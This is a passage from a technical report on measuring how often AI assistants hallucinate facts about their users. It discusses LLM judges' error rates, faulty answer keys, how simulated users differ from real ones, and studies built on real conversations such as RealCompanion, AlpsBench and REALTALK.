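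A control set can be too small to reveal harm. A setting that gave another answering model, Grok 4.6, more time to reason did no harm on a control set of 60 questions but lowered its score from 476 to 461 in a full run. The setting made about 3.4% of right answers wrong, and Chanhnourack calculates about a 13% chance that a control set of 60 would show no such errors.

Chanhnourack used all 500 questions while developing Archivist and says the scores therefore can't show how it would do on new ones. No independent person checked the disputed verdicts, and the code that selects the passages is private. The three changed verdicts come from a single repetition, which may not be typical. In a later experiment, GPT-4o judged 144 saved answers three times under each of two versions of the instructions. Its verdicts never changed between repetitions, and the choice of instructions affected its verdicts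 on only one question.

### When real hallucinations are rare

Even a fairly good judge can produce a very misleading hallucination rate if most answers are fine. Suppose an assistant hallucinates in 2% of its answers, and the judge catches 90% of hallucinations but wrongly flags 5% of good answers. Out of 1,000 answers:

- 20 are hallucinations, and the judge flags 18 of them.
- 980 are good, and the judge flags 49 of them.

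The judge therefore flags 67 answers as hallucinations, a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers contain no hallucination.

False alarms also make improvements hard to see. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%. To detect that improvement reliably, a developer would need about 2,300 questions per system with perfect marking, but about 12,800 with this judge.

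If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can recover the true rate. The judge flags a share of the hallucinations and a share of the good answers:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%.

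In practice, the developer has to estimate both rates by having people check some verdicts, and the correction is only as accurate as those estimates. The table shows what happens when people check different numbers of good answers and find each time that the judge wrongly flagged 5%. The observed rate stays at 6.7% and the sensitivity at 90%.

| Good answers checked | Wrongly flagged | 95% interval for the false-alarm rate | Corrected hallucination rate |
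|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 0% to 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 0.2% to 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 1.5% to 2.5% |

(In the first row, the formula gives a negative rate at the lower end, which the table shows as zero.)

A hundred checked answers are too few here to distinguish an assistant that never hallucinates from one that does so in nearly 6% of its answers. Uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity matters much less. If people checked only 20 hallucinations and the judge caught 18, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 99%, but the corrected rate would only range from 2.7% to 1.8%.

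When hallucinations are rare, it is often easier to have a person read every answer the judge flags and remove the false alarms than to correct for them with a formula. In the example, the person would read 67 of the 1,000 answers. They should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, to look for hallucinations the judge missed.

A developer who uses the formula should estimate the judge's error rates on answers from the test being scored. The judge that Yu and colleagues checked rejected 2% of correct answers on LongMemEval and 12% on LoCoMo. Using the LongMemEval rate to correct a LoCoMo score would leave most of these wrong rejections uncorrected.

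### Checking a small test by hand

One faulty entry in the answer key can change the measured hallucination rate by 10 percentage points in a test of ten questions, but by only 0.1 points in a test of 1,000.

However, a large test will usually contain more faulty entries. If 6.4% of entries are faulty, as in LoCoMo, a ten-question test has a 48% chance of containing at least one. A test of 1,000 questions will contain about 64. These can raise the rate by more than six points, and writing more questions in the same way will not reduce that error.

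A small test's main advantage is that people can check all of it. Someone can compare Maren's ten questions with the twelve fields of her record in a few minutes, then mark the ten responses without an automatic judge. At one minute per verdict, the three annotators who each checked 5,068 verdicts would have needed about 250 hours in total.

A hand check should cover every question, including those the assistant seems to have answered correctly. Chanhnourack checked the LongMemEval key only on the questions that one model had failed, and found seven debatable entries and one clear error, an answer of "15 weeks" for two events that were 81 days apart. Checking only failed questions misses any faulty entry where the model made the same mistake as the key.

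Checkers can be wrong too. Chanhnourack first listed a $500 workshop fee in the reference answer as a second clear error, believing it appeared nowhere in the conversation, but later found the message in which the user mentions paying it. It therefore helps to have two people check each entry separately, at least one of whom did not write the questions, and to have them consult the original conversation whenever they disagree.

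## Comparisons of simulated users with real ones

A correct answer key and a careful judge ensure that a test's conversations are marked correctly, but those conversations may be unlike the ones real people have. In many synthetic tests, a language model called a user simulator plays the user. It may state facts more plainly than a person would, or accept mistakes that a person would challenge. Several studies comparing simulators with people show clearly that the two behave differently, but how this affects the hallucination rate is much less clear.

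### People and programs on similar tasks

For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) recruited 146 people, who held 2,124 conversations with AI assistants about choosing gifts, planning trips, planning meals and learning skills. GPT models simulated the users in another 1,856 conversations on the same four subjects. Participants filled in their own profiles under nine headings, such as occupation, personality and spending habits. Each simulated user had one of 85 invented profiles with the same headings. The assistant received the general subject but not the user's profile or the details of the task.

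| Measure | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| User messages per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tokens per user message | 37 | 178 |
| Polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| No feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Specificity of questions (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Reliance on earlier messages (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.12 |
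| Tokens per assistant reply | 1,308 | 496 |

(GPT-4o made the classifications in the third to eighth rows. On a sample, it agreed with human checkers at least 89% of the time.)

If Maren Tolliver were simulated in this way, she might thank the assistant for its wonderful ideas, explain over several sentences that she is a librarian with a nine-year-old daughter, and promise to book the train tickets. A real Maren would more likely type "half term ideas leeds" and then ask her next question without commenting on the answer. With a real user, the assistant more often has to work out what a short message means from earlier ones.

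The simulated conversations were simpler in some ways, but when the task was to learn a skill, the simulators' questions were more specific than those of real users. Wang and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to ask precise questions about a skill they don't yet have.

### Did real users encounter more hallucinations?

Wang and colleagues also report significantly more hallucinations in the conversations with real users, both per conversation and per reply. They attribute this to people asking for details such as specific weather forecasts or web addresses, which the assistants could not supply reliably. If that is right, tests with simulated users will make assistants look more reliable than they are. But the two sets of conversations differed in other ways that could also explain the result.

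Participants flagged hallucinations in their own conversations, while third-party annotators marked those in the simulated conversations. Someone who asked about a familiar city may notice an invented restaurant that an outsider would miss. The satisfaction ratings suggest that the two groups also had different standards. Annotators rated the replies to simulated users 1.87 out of 2 for detail on average, while participants rated theirs only 1.65, even though the replies they received were more than twice as long.

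The length of the replies may matter even more, because a longer reply gives the assistant more chances to make an error. Real users received about 5,800 tokens from the assistant per conversation, and simulated users about 1,900. Suppose every assistant made one error per 10,000 tokens, regardless of the user. If the errors fell at random in conversations of average length, about 44% of the real conversations would contain at least one, compared with 17% of the simulated ones. About 12% of replies to real users would contain an error, compared with 5% of replies to simulated users.

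The tasks and the assistants differed too. The people worked from 79 task descriptions and the simulated users from 22. The simulated users talked only to GPT models, while the people were assigned at random to GPT models, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek V3.

To check whether the choice of assistant explained their results, Wang and colleagues divided the real users' conversations into those with GPT models and those with other models. The two groups did not differ significantly on several measures, including politeness and promises to follow advice. They differed on others, but both groups still differed from the simulated users in the same way. For example, 76.5% of people gave no feedback to GPT models and 68.6% gave none to the other models, while nearly every simulated user gave some.

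This is good evidence that the differences in how users behaved did not come from the choice of assistant. It doesn't settle the question about hallucination, because Wang and colleagues don't report hallucination rates separately for the two groups of models. Even if the rates were equal, there would still be a difference in who marked the conversations. A fairer test would use one assistant for both kinds of user, have the same people mark all the conversations without knowing which were simulated, and count errors per claim.

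Wang and colleagues' examples are also errors about the world, and an assistant prone to those might not be prone to inventing facts about its user.

### Eight ways to compare conversations

A conversation can look realistic even if the simulator that produced it behaves unlike real users overall. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding assistants, four annotators saw pairs of conversations and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they did little or no better than chance. But an annotator who sees a simulated user thank the assistant warmly can't tell from that one conversation whether the simulator always does so.

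Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, therefore compare whole sets of conversations. Their framework, realsim, starts with about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. A language model summarizes what each user was trying to do, and a simulator then attempts the same task with an assistant. The framework compares the real and simulated sets in eight respects:

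- **Intent:** what the user asks for, such as information or a piece of writing.
- **Feedback:** whether the user praises, criticizes or ignores the reply.
- **Emotion:** the feelings the user expresses.
- **Identity:** what users reveal about themselves, including health, relationships and plans.
- **Knowledge:** what the user seems to know about the subject.
- **Length:** the number of messages and words.
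- **Language:** readability and range of vocabulary.
- **Errors:** mistakes in grammar and spelling.

For categories such as feedback, the framework uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each label's share of real messages and its share of simulated ones. This equals the share of simulated labels that would have to change to match the real distribution. If 70% of real messages and 30% of simulated ones contained no feedback, and the rest contained praise, the distance would be 40 points. The feedback distance was about 45 points for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for GPT-5.2, and only 7 for UserLM, a model that other researchers had trained on real users' messages.

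Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six prompt-based simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102, and gave much more praise. Most also made fewer language errors, although one of the two GPT-5.2 versions made about as many as real users. UserLM was closest to real users in most respects, but it had the advantage of being trained on data from one of the two collections that supplied the real conversations. It also wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation, and when applying for jobs it left out the former clients and coworkers whom real applicants mentioned.

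The results on identity matter most for tests of personal memory. All the prompted simulators revealed too much about themselves, and giving them a persona suited to the task made this worse. GPT-5.2's identity score, where zero means a perfect match with real users, rose from 58 with a generic persona to 92 with a detailed one, and it wrote three times as many words. Profile-based memory tests also give the simulator a detailed persona, so they may have the same problem. If a synthetic user states every relevant fact, the assistant has less to guess.

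Liu and colleagues warn that simulated users could make evaluations too optimistic. However, they did not measure whether the assistant made fewer errors with simulated users than with real ones, and the real conversations they used may not reflect how people use chatbots today.

### The same amount of disclosure, but different facts

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude play each person in a conversation with a chatbot. The prompt, which a psychotherapist helped write, told Claude to treat personal information as private and to speak briefly. Another model then read each conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and severity of depression. The researchers compared the results with those from transcripts of real counseling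 sessions.

The overall amount of disclosure was almost the same, with the model finding evidence of 9.03 attributes per synthetic conversation and 9.11 per real one. But 17 of the 21 attributes appeared at significantly different rates.

| Attribute | Synthetic conversations | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of depression | 85.8% | 27.4% |
| Current or past mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
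| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |
| Educational level | 27.9% | 59.9% |

When Claude played someone in distress, it talked mainly about symptoms. Real people often reveal their age or sex in passing, for instance by mentioning a family role. A hallucination test needs such remarks because a model may infer too much from them. A developer who compared only the averages of 9.03 and 9.11 would not notice that Claude rarely made them.

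The emotional tone of the synthetic users' messages also varied much less. The researchers scored the words in each message with a dictionary of emotional associations and measured how much the scores varied over a conversation. For arousal (how calm or agitated the words are), the effect size was 0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that a random real conversation would vary more than a random synthetic one about 96% of the time.

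Some of this difference may come from the method. Real clients spoke in shorter turns, and averages over fewer words vary more. The real clients were also talking to human counselors, who may ask about family and background more than a chatbot does, so the comparison can't separate the effect of simulating the user from the effect of replacing the counselor.

The researchers checked the synthetic conversations against the profiles and found that the model's first guess was wrong for 23.5% of the attributes it inferred. The real sessions had no profiles to check against, so some of the 9.11 attributes may be wrong guesses.

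### Why synthetic replies are easier to learn

Developers also use synthetic conversations to improve their systems, and these results too may not carry over to real users. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, describe an experiment from HumanLM, a Stanford project that trains models to imitate people. They trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies to online posts and another on about 10,000 real replies, using the same method and amount of computing. The training rewarded each model for writing replies close in meaning to those in its training set. The reward rose steadily with the synthetic replies but barely moved with the real ones.

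To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable the replies were to Qwen3-8B, which had seen neither set, by averaging the log probability it gave each token. Replies from GPT-4o-mini, a different company's model, were about as predictable to Qwen as its own. Real replies were less predictable and varied much more. When asked whether social media and politics are ruining people's lives, the models agreed or disagreed for similar reasons, while some people mocked the question.

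Wu and Khatua conclude that language models are converging on similar ways of writing, so training on synthetic replies mostly teaches a model to stay within a range they already share. The reward may have stayed flat for a simpler reason. If one person mocks a post and another agrees with it, no model can predict from the post alone which reply it should match, so its score could stay low even if it wrote convincing replies.

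Wu and Khatua also do not report testing whether a model trained on synthetic replies would do better with real ones. Their experiment does show that a training method can look successful on synthetic data but achieve almost nothing on real data. They limit their conclusion to their own case and suggest that more varied prompts, or a small number of real examples, could make synthetic data more useful.

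Memory systems could have a similar problem, since a model that extracts facts from conversations may interpret another model's sentences more easily than Maren's. The experiment did not test this.

### Do easier users lower the error rate?

None of these studies compared how often the same assistant made unsupported statements about simulated and real users. The closest evidence comes from τ-bench, a customer-service test that measures whether an AI agent completes tasks such as returning an order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the user in τ-bench's 165 tasks. It found that the simulators were too cooperative, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

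Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rates with simulated users were lower than with real people on some tasks and higher on others. They tested one agent, GPT-4o, with people from four countries on 18 of the retail tasks. On the tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with people.

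Part of this pattern comes from how they chose the tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated user and picked three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. A task that failed all five times may have done so by chance, and would probably succeed more often in a new set of runs even with the same simulator. The average success rate across all tasks is more informative. It was 50% for simulated users, because of the way tasks were picked, and 45.2% for people in the United States.

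The average success rate also hides a difference between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost the same as with the simulator, but only 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator can therefore predict the success rate well for one group and badly for another.

Conversations with real and simulated users also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. People misunderstood instructions or followed only some of them. In a memory test, a real user might similarly misremember what they told the assistant last month, which a simulator with a fixed profile is less likely to do.

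The questions may affect the hallucination rate more than the user's manner does. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared two sets of questions for a university chatbot in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the university's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 that they had recently needed answered. The students' questions, such as "Session end date?", averaged 6.8 words, and the synthetic ones averaged 15.7.

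Each synthetic question could be answered from a single document, but 49% of the students' questions could not. These questions were ambiguous, needed live information, or depended on the student's own circumstances. An assistant should often decline such questions or ask for more detail, which the synthetic set did not test.

Suppose an assistant invents answers to 30% of unanswerable questions and gets 2% of answerable ones wrong. In a test where 6% of questions are unanswerable, as in LongMemEval, it would hallucinate on 3.7% of all questions. If 49% were unanswerable, the rate for the same assistant would be 15.7%. The students' questions came from a survey, which may have made them shorter than questions in a real chat, and the share of unanswerable questions would be different for questions about personal facts. A developer has to find out that share to estimate the hallucination rate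 in real use.

### Do synthetic tests rank systems correctly?

A test could give the wrong hallucination rate and still show correctly which of two systems is better. The available studies compare other kinds of performance, usually with Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

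In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested systems that search a set of documents and have a language model answer from the results. Many memory systems work the same way. They used four document collections, each with about 100 questions written by humans and 100 by GPT-4o.

The first comparison covered four search settings, which differed mainly in how many passages the model received. Synthetic and human questions produced similar rankings of the settings, with an average τ of 0.84 on one measure of answer quality and 0.67 on two others. The second comparison covered five language models with the search settings fixed. Here the rankings often disagreed, and on some measures τ was negative.

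The good result is weaker than it looks, partly because it compares only four systems. Two unrelated rankings of four systems would reach a τ of at least 0.67 one time in six, although agreement across several collections makes chance a less likely explanation. The settings were also easy to rank, because giving the model more passages usually helped. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the poor result arose because synthetic questions are simpler and may favor the style of GPT-4o, which was also one of the five models. They did no significance tests because they had so few systems.

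Kucia and Gawlik found that a search method's clear lead on synthetic questions can disappear with real ones. They tested three methods of searching the university's documents and measured how often the right document was among the first five results. They could use only the 165 student questions that had a matching document.

| Search method | Synthetic questions | Student questions | Time per question |
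|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 s |
| By meaning, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 s |
| By meaning and keywords, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 s |

Adding keywords helped with long, detailed questions but not with short ones. A developer who saw only the synthetic results would choose the slowest method. The student results are better described as a tie than as the inverted ranking Kucia and Gawlik report, because the two scores, 54.5% and 52.7% of 165 questions, are only three questions apart.

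Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random sets of 165 synthetic questions, and the slowest method scored at least 82.4% on every set. A small synthetic set would have produced the same misleading result as the large one, and adding more synthetic questions would not have revealed the problem.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and largest of the three tests of rankings. It used 351 sessions in which real people had asked AI agents to make things such as web apps and games. Six simulators repeated the sessions with nine agents. A language model classified the users' reactions, and the researchers ranked the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed. They compared this ranking with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

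The highest τ, 0.67, came from a simulator from an earlier test, *SimulatorArena* (2025), which put 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents in the right order. The simulator with the best overall score, which also counted how realistically it behaved, reached only 0.44, with ten pairs in the wrong order. Two unrelated rankings would agree at least that well about 6% of the time.

A realistic simulator is therefore not necessarily useful for ranking agents. Zhou and colleagues describe a simulated user who wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, and another supplied only text prompts for generating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". If it also praised invented facts as much as correct ones, its reactions would not distinguish a careful assistant from a careless one. A memory test thus needs a separate judge to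 check each reply against the profile record.

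## Measurements on real people's conversations

Testers who doubt that simulated users behave like real ones can build a test from real conversations. Four research groups have done so, and OpenAI has measured errors in replies to the kinds of prompts that ChatGPT's users send. Their results show what synthetic tests tend to leave out, such as long stretches of chat that need no memory and users who pretend to be someone else. But none of these studies measures how often models hallucinate personal facts in ordinary use, partly because someone reading a stranger's chats often can't tell what is true of that person.

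### Ten people and an AI companion

In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, an app in which the user chats with the same friendly character day after day. The conversations last 36 to 120 days each and contain 27,218 messages in total, 12,795 of them from users.

Nobody wrote these messages for a test, so they show how often an assistant needs its memory. Behnam and colleagues randomly sampled the users' messages and got 1,169 usable ones. They used language models to identify what each message referred to and to check the result against the conversation.

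| What the reply needed | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The current thread | 1,009 | 86.3% |
| Nothing said earlier | 120 | 10.3% |
| The companion's own past behavior | 17 | 1.5% |
| A stored fact about the user | 13 | 1.1% |
| A particular earlier exchange | 10 | 0.9% |

Only the 40 messages in the last three rows, or 3.4%, needed anything from outside the current thread. Such messages can be very short. For example, one user says Julian is their "exact standard", and a sensible reply requires knowing that the user earlier mentioned a crush on Julian.

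The true share could be lower or higher than 3.4%. For 25 of the 40 messages, the ten messages just before them already contained the necessary information, and leaving out those 25 lowers the share to 1.3%. But the checking procedure could discard a link to the past and never add one, so it may have missed some. In a search of 11,369 of the users' other messages, the share was 3.2%, or 1.7% on a more conservative reading. The 95% interval for the original figure, 2.5% to 4.6%, treats messages from the same ten people as independent, so it is probably too narrow for companion users in general.

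When a reply depended on earlier messages, those messages were usually far back. Behnam and colleagues combined the 40 messages with 364 similar ones from their search. The furthest message that a reply needed was a median of 2,157 messages earlier, and the nearest was a median of 450 earlier. A 128,000-token context window would hold everything needed in 45% of these cases. However, two people sent 336 of the 404 messages, and someone who sent only a few dozen messages could not have referred back that far.

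These figures matter when estimating the error rate in ordinary use from a test score. In most memory tests, including Maren Tolliver's, every answerable question needs a stored fact. Suppose an assistant gets 20% of such questions wrong and also invents something about the user in 1% of its other replies. If 3.4% of real messages need a stored fact, wrong answers to them make up about 0.7% of all replies, and inventions in the other replies make up nearly 1%. More than half of the errors would then occur in kinds of replies the test doesn't cover.

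### Written questions are easier

Behnam and colleagues also had a language model write questions that a tester might ask about the ten people, and 3,235 of these were usable. They then compared how well software could sort the real messages and the model's questions.

One detector was a language model that saw a real message and the three before it, and judged whether the reply needed the past. It scored 0.60, which is the chance that it would rate a message that needs the past above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At the setting the researchers used, it caught 6 of the 40 messages that needed the past and wrongly flagged 40 that didn't. A detector given a written question and three retrieved messages scored 0.80. A simpler method, based on how many words a message shared with the history, scored 0.55 on real messages and 0.70 on written questions.

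Behnam and colleagues suggest that written questions share more words with the passages that answer them. For example, "What did I tell you about makeup?" includes a search term, while a user who mentions Julian in passing isn't asking for anything. But the gap can't be attributed to wording alone, because the detector's task also differed. With real messages, it had to decide whether past conversation was relevant, and with written questions, whether an answer existed.

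An average over all messages can hide failures on replies that need context from outside the thread. In the combined set of test messages, among replies that needed some context, the five most recent messages included a needed one 95.9% of the time. For replies that needed something outside the thread, the figure was 2.2%. Keyword search found a needed message in 24.8% of those cases.

The study comes closest to measuring a hallucination rate with 63 written questions that the conversations don't answer. A memory system that the paper calls the Codex port declined to answer 80% of them, averaged over the ten people. Another system, Supermemory, was tested on an earlier version of the data for only two people, and declined all such questions about one of them and 63% of those about the other. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few questions per person, and they apply to questions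 written by a tester, not ones the users asked.

### Bringing up the past when nothing calls for it

An assistant with a memory can also mention personal details that are irrelevant to the conversation. Behnam and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash reply to the same messages with different amounts of context. A second model judged whether each reply contained a specific detail about the past that the user's latest message did not supply. The table gives the share of replies that contained such a detail.

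| Earlier messages supplied | Past not needed (120 messages) | Past needed (404 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Last three | 46.7% | 34.7% |
| Only those recorded as necessary | 29.2% | 69.8% |
| Last ten | 54.2% | 47.5% |
| Ten from keyword search, headed "retrieved memories" | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| The same ten, headed "earlier messages from this chat" | 50.8% | 48.5% |

(In the third row, 56 of the 120 prompts contained no earlier messages because the reply needed none, which helps explain the low rate.)

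When given no history, the model never invented a shared past in its replies to these 120 messages or to another 434 that opened a new session. This result is good but limited, because ordinary messages seldom lead a model to invent a memory. When Hu and colleagues asked about events that had never happened, most of the models they tested did badly even without a memory system.

Once the model had some history, it brought up that history in about half of the replies that didn't need it. The mere presence of earlier messages may have prompted the model to mention them. The figure is not a hallucination rate, since the judge counted correct details as well as wrong ones. It also doesn't measure how often users would find the reminder unwelcome. A reply that picks up a detail from two messages ago also counts as bringing up the past, although this is normal in most conversations.

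The heading seems to matter too. When the ten messages were called "retrieved memories", the rate was 10 points higher where the past wasn't needed and 14 points higher where it was. However, that version listed the messages by relevance and the other listed them by date, so the order may account for part of the difference. A developer can easily test the heading's effect by changing only the heading.

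Average scores for the quality of replies can give too much credit to memory. In the random sample, replacing the last three messages with those recorded as necessary raised the score by 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 2. The gain is a weighted average of the gains for the 3.4% of messages that needed the past and the 96.6% that didn't:

0.034 × 0.125 + 0.966 × 0.107 = 0.004 + 0.104 = 0.108

About 96% of the improvement therefore came from messages that needed nothing from outside the thread, probably because the model was given better-chosen recent messages. The gain was much larger, at 0.455, among the 167 test messages whose reference reply drew on the distant past.

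### Reading too much into a person

Behnam and colleagues also had three AI agent systems read each person's whole history and describe that person under headings such as personality, habits and occupation. They compared the descriptions with a reference version, using two measures:

precision = entries that match the reference / entries the system wrote

recall = entries that match the reference / entries in the reference

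Recall was between 0.86 and 0.89, so the systems missed little. Precision was only 0.56 to 0.59, which means that for every 100 entries that matched, the systems wrote another 70 to 80 that did not. Behnam and colleagues conclude that AI systems infer more about people than those people revealed.

The paper's appendix weakens that conclusion. The software that produced the reference cut off some of its input, at one stage after 14,000 characters. For the four people with the longest histories, it had found evidence for 18 to 20 personality traits each, but the finished reference kept only two to six. The agents listed many traits for these people that the reference lacked, and the software had found evidence for between 83% and 94% of those traits. Many of the apparent inventions therefore come from omissions in the reference. Strict matching adds other false errors because it counts an accurate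 paraphrase of someone's occupation as wrong.

A precision of 0.56 therefore does not mean that 44% of the entries were hallucinations, and the similarity to the over-inference rates in MirageBench is a coincidence. Some of the extra entries may well be over-inference, but someone would have to check them against the conversations to know how many.

The process of building the profile records measured unsupported claims more directly. Software proposed 7,176 facts about the ten people. A check rejected 2,654 of them (37%) because they cited no message, the cited messages did not support them, or the evidence was unreliable. After duplicates were removed and a second search was run for missing facts, there were 3,580 facts. A later audit examined 3,378 of these and judged 455 (13%) unsupported. The software may have proposed facts more freely than a commercial memory system would, because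 its proposals were going to be checked. Still, a developer whose system stores facts without such a check has good reason to examine a sample for unsupported ones.

The records were also much emptier than Maren's. Of 160 slots for demographic facts, 147 were empty, because people talked about their families, health and worries but rarely stated the facts a census asks for. More conversation helped only a little, since the person with 115 messages left 26 of 39 slots in the full description empty and the person with 12,627 messages still left 19 empty. A test that starts from a complete record doesn't measure how an assistant behaves when most of the record is empty.

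### What anonymizing did to the conversations

To protect the ten people, Behnam and colleagues had a language model rewrite every message and replaced real names with consistent substitutes. The published text preserves what people brought up and when, but not how they worded it. That removes one of the main reasons for using real conversations, since people write less predictably than language models do. The researchers could not measure how the rewriting affected their results without releasing the original text.

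The rewriting also damaged the test by changing some facts after a model had written questions about them. A question might refer to Tuesday, for example, when the day in the conversation was now Wednesday. An audit found faults in 51.3% of the questions as first delivered. The paper gives the share still faulty after repairs as 28.8% in one place and 3.8% in others. Checks found fewer faults in the labels for the real messages. A model that had not helped to create the labels disagreed with 7 of the 1,533 reference replies, and people who read 119 of the items it had passed found no faulty replies or references.

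Models produced most of the labels, and the ten people did not review the descriptions of themselves. Two of the ten supplied 73% of the messages. All ten had chosen the same companion app, and people who use an assistant for work may refer to the past more often.

### Hints and role-play in 2,500 chats

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers far more people but contains less information about each. It uses 2,500 long dialogues, each with 6 to 249 turns, selected from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between about 90,000 users and AI assistants.

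The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 first listed the personal facts and preferences in each dialogue. GPT-5.2 then used these lists to write new questions and reference answers, so the questions didn't come from the users themselves. Two annotators checked the material independently, and a further review settled their disagreements. The dialogues aren't a random sample of users' conversations, because Xiao and colleagues kept only those in which a user had implied something personal without stating it.

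The first task was to extract facts about the user. Xiao and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.674, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with 0.672. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an advantage, since it had drafted the answer key and judged which facts matched. The two annotators' lists had an F1 of only 0.763 against each other, so some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as a personal fact.

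Memory systems found more of the facts than GPT-4.1-mini, the model they all ran on, but most of them also stored much more information that was not in the key.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 30% | 36% |
| Mem0 | 45% | 69% |
| MemOS | 33% | 82% |
| A-Mem | 14% | 88% |
| EverMemOS | 5% | 93% |

At 5% precision, a system stores about twenty entries for each one that matches the key. Most of the other nineteen may be accurate but not personal, as when a system notes every recipe a user asks about. The judge also agreed with human experts on only 73% of cases in this task, so the table is better evidence of how much each system stores than of how much it makes up.

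Some models found far fewer of the facts that users implied than of those they stated directly. GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of the stated facts and 0.3% of the implied ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 found 54% and 47%. Xiao and colleagues found that generated dialogues were less varied than real ones and stated personal facts more openly. A synthetic test could therefore overrate a model like GPT-4.1-mini much more than one like DeepSeek-V3.2.

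The part of AlpsBench most relevant to hallucination deals with role-play. Real users write stories and pretend to be other people, and an assistant that stores those details may later present them as facts. In the paper's example, a middle-aged professional once played a student, and the assistant must leave the student's details out of a résumé. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 84% of such cases correctly, GPT-5.2 66%, and Gemini 3 Flash 30%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 26% without a memory system and between 14% and 22% with each of the seven memory systems that Xiao and colleagues tried.

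All seven systems may have lost the context that marked a detail as fiction, much as a memory system in MemFail kept Captain Aurelio's proverb but lost the condition attached to it. Newer models may do better, but a test can't detect this kind of error if its synthetic users only say true things about their own profiles.

Behnam and colleagues point out that WildChat's users come to a general assistant with tasks, so even the longest dialogues are a series of requests. These dialogues show little of what an assistant might learn from months of daily conversation.

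### Three weeks of messages between people

For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25 to chat through a messaging app. Each person talked to two partners, which produced ten conversations lasting 16 to 21 days. Several of the researchers had also created LoCoMo, and they made the new dataset similar in form so they could compare real conversations with generated ones.

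The people wrote with typos, slang and abbreviations, and often split a thought over several messages. They sent an average of 2.3 messages in a row, with a maximum of 68. Half of the replies came within about two minutes, but one took nearly 28 hours. The speakers in LoCoMo showed a narrower range of emotions than the real people did, and much more empathy, even when the subject was unpleasant. They also differed less from one another. Tuning a memory system on LoCoMo may therefore give it few examples of facts that are misspelled or spread over several short messages.

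Even so, the conversations were not entirely natural. The researchers asked everyone to send at least 50 messages a day, tell personal stories, and mention times and places. They also asked people to chat as friends would, and people may tell friends different things than they tell an assistant.

Separate annotators wrote 728 questions about the conversations, although the paper's counts for the three question types add up to 734. GPT-4o answered the questions twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only a list of events that annotators had compiled. The table gives the share of correct answers.

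| Type of question | Whole conversation | List of events |
|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from several days | 51.9% | 26.6% |
| Working out when things happened | 73.7% | 50.1% |
| Applying common sense | 62.1% | 34.8% |

The list of events stands in for a memory system that stores short statements. Although people wrote the list, it left out much of the information needed to answer the questions. A developer who replaces old conversations with summaries should expect to lose information too, though probably not the same amount, since these annotators didn't know which facts would be needed later. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and an audit of LoCoMo found that this model accepted most vague wrong answers, so the true scores may be lower.

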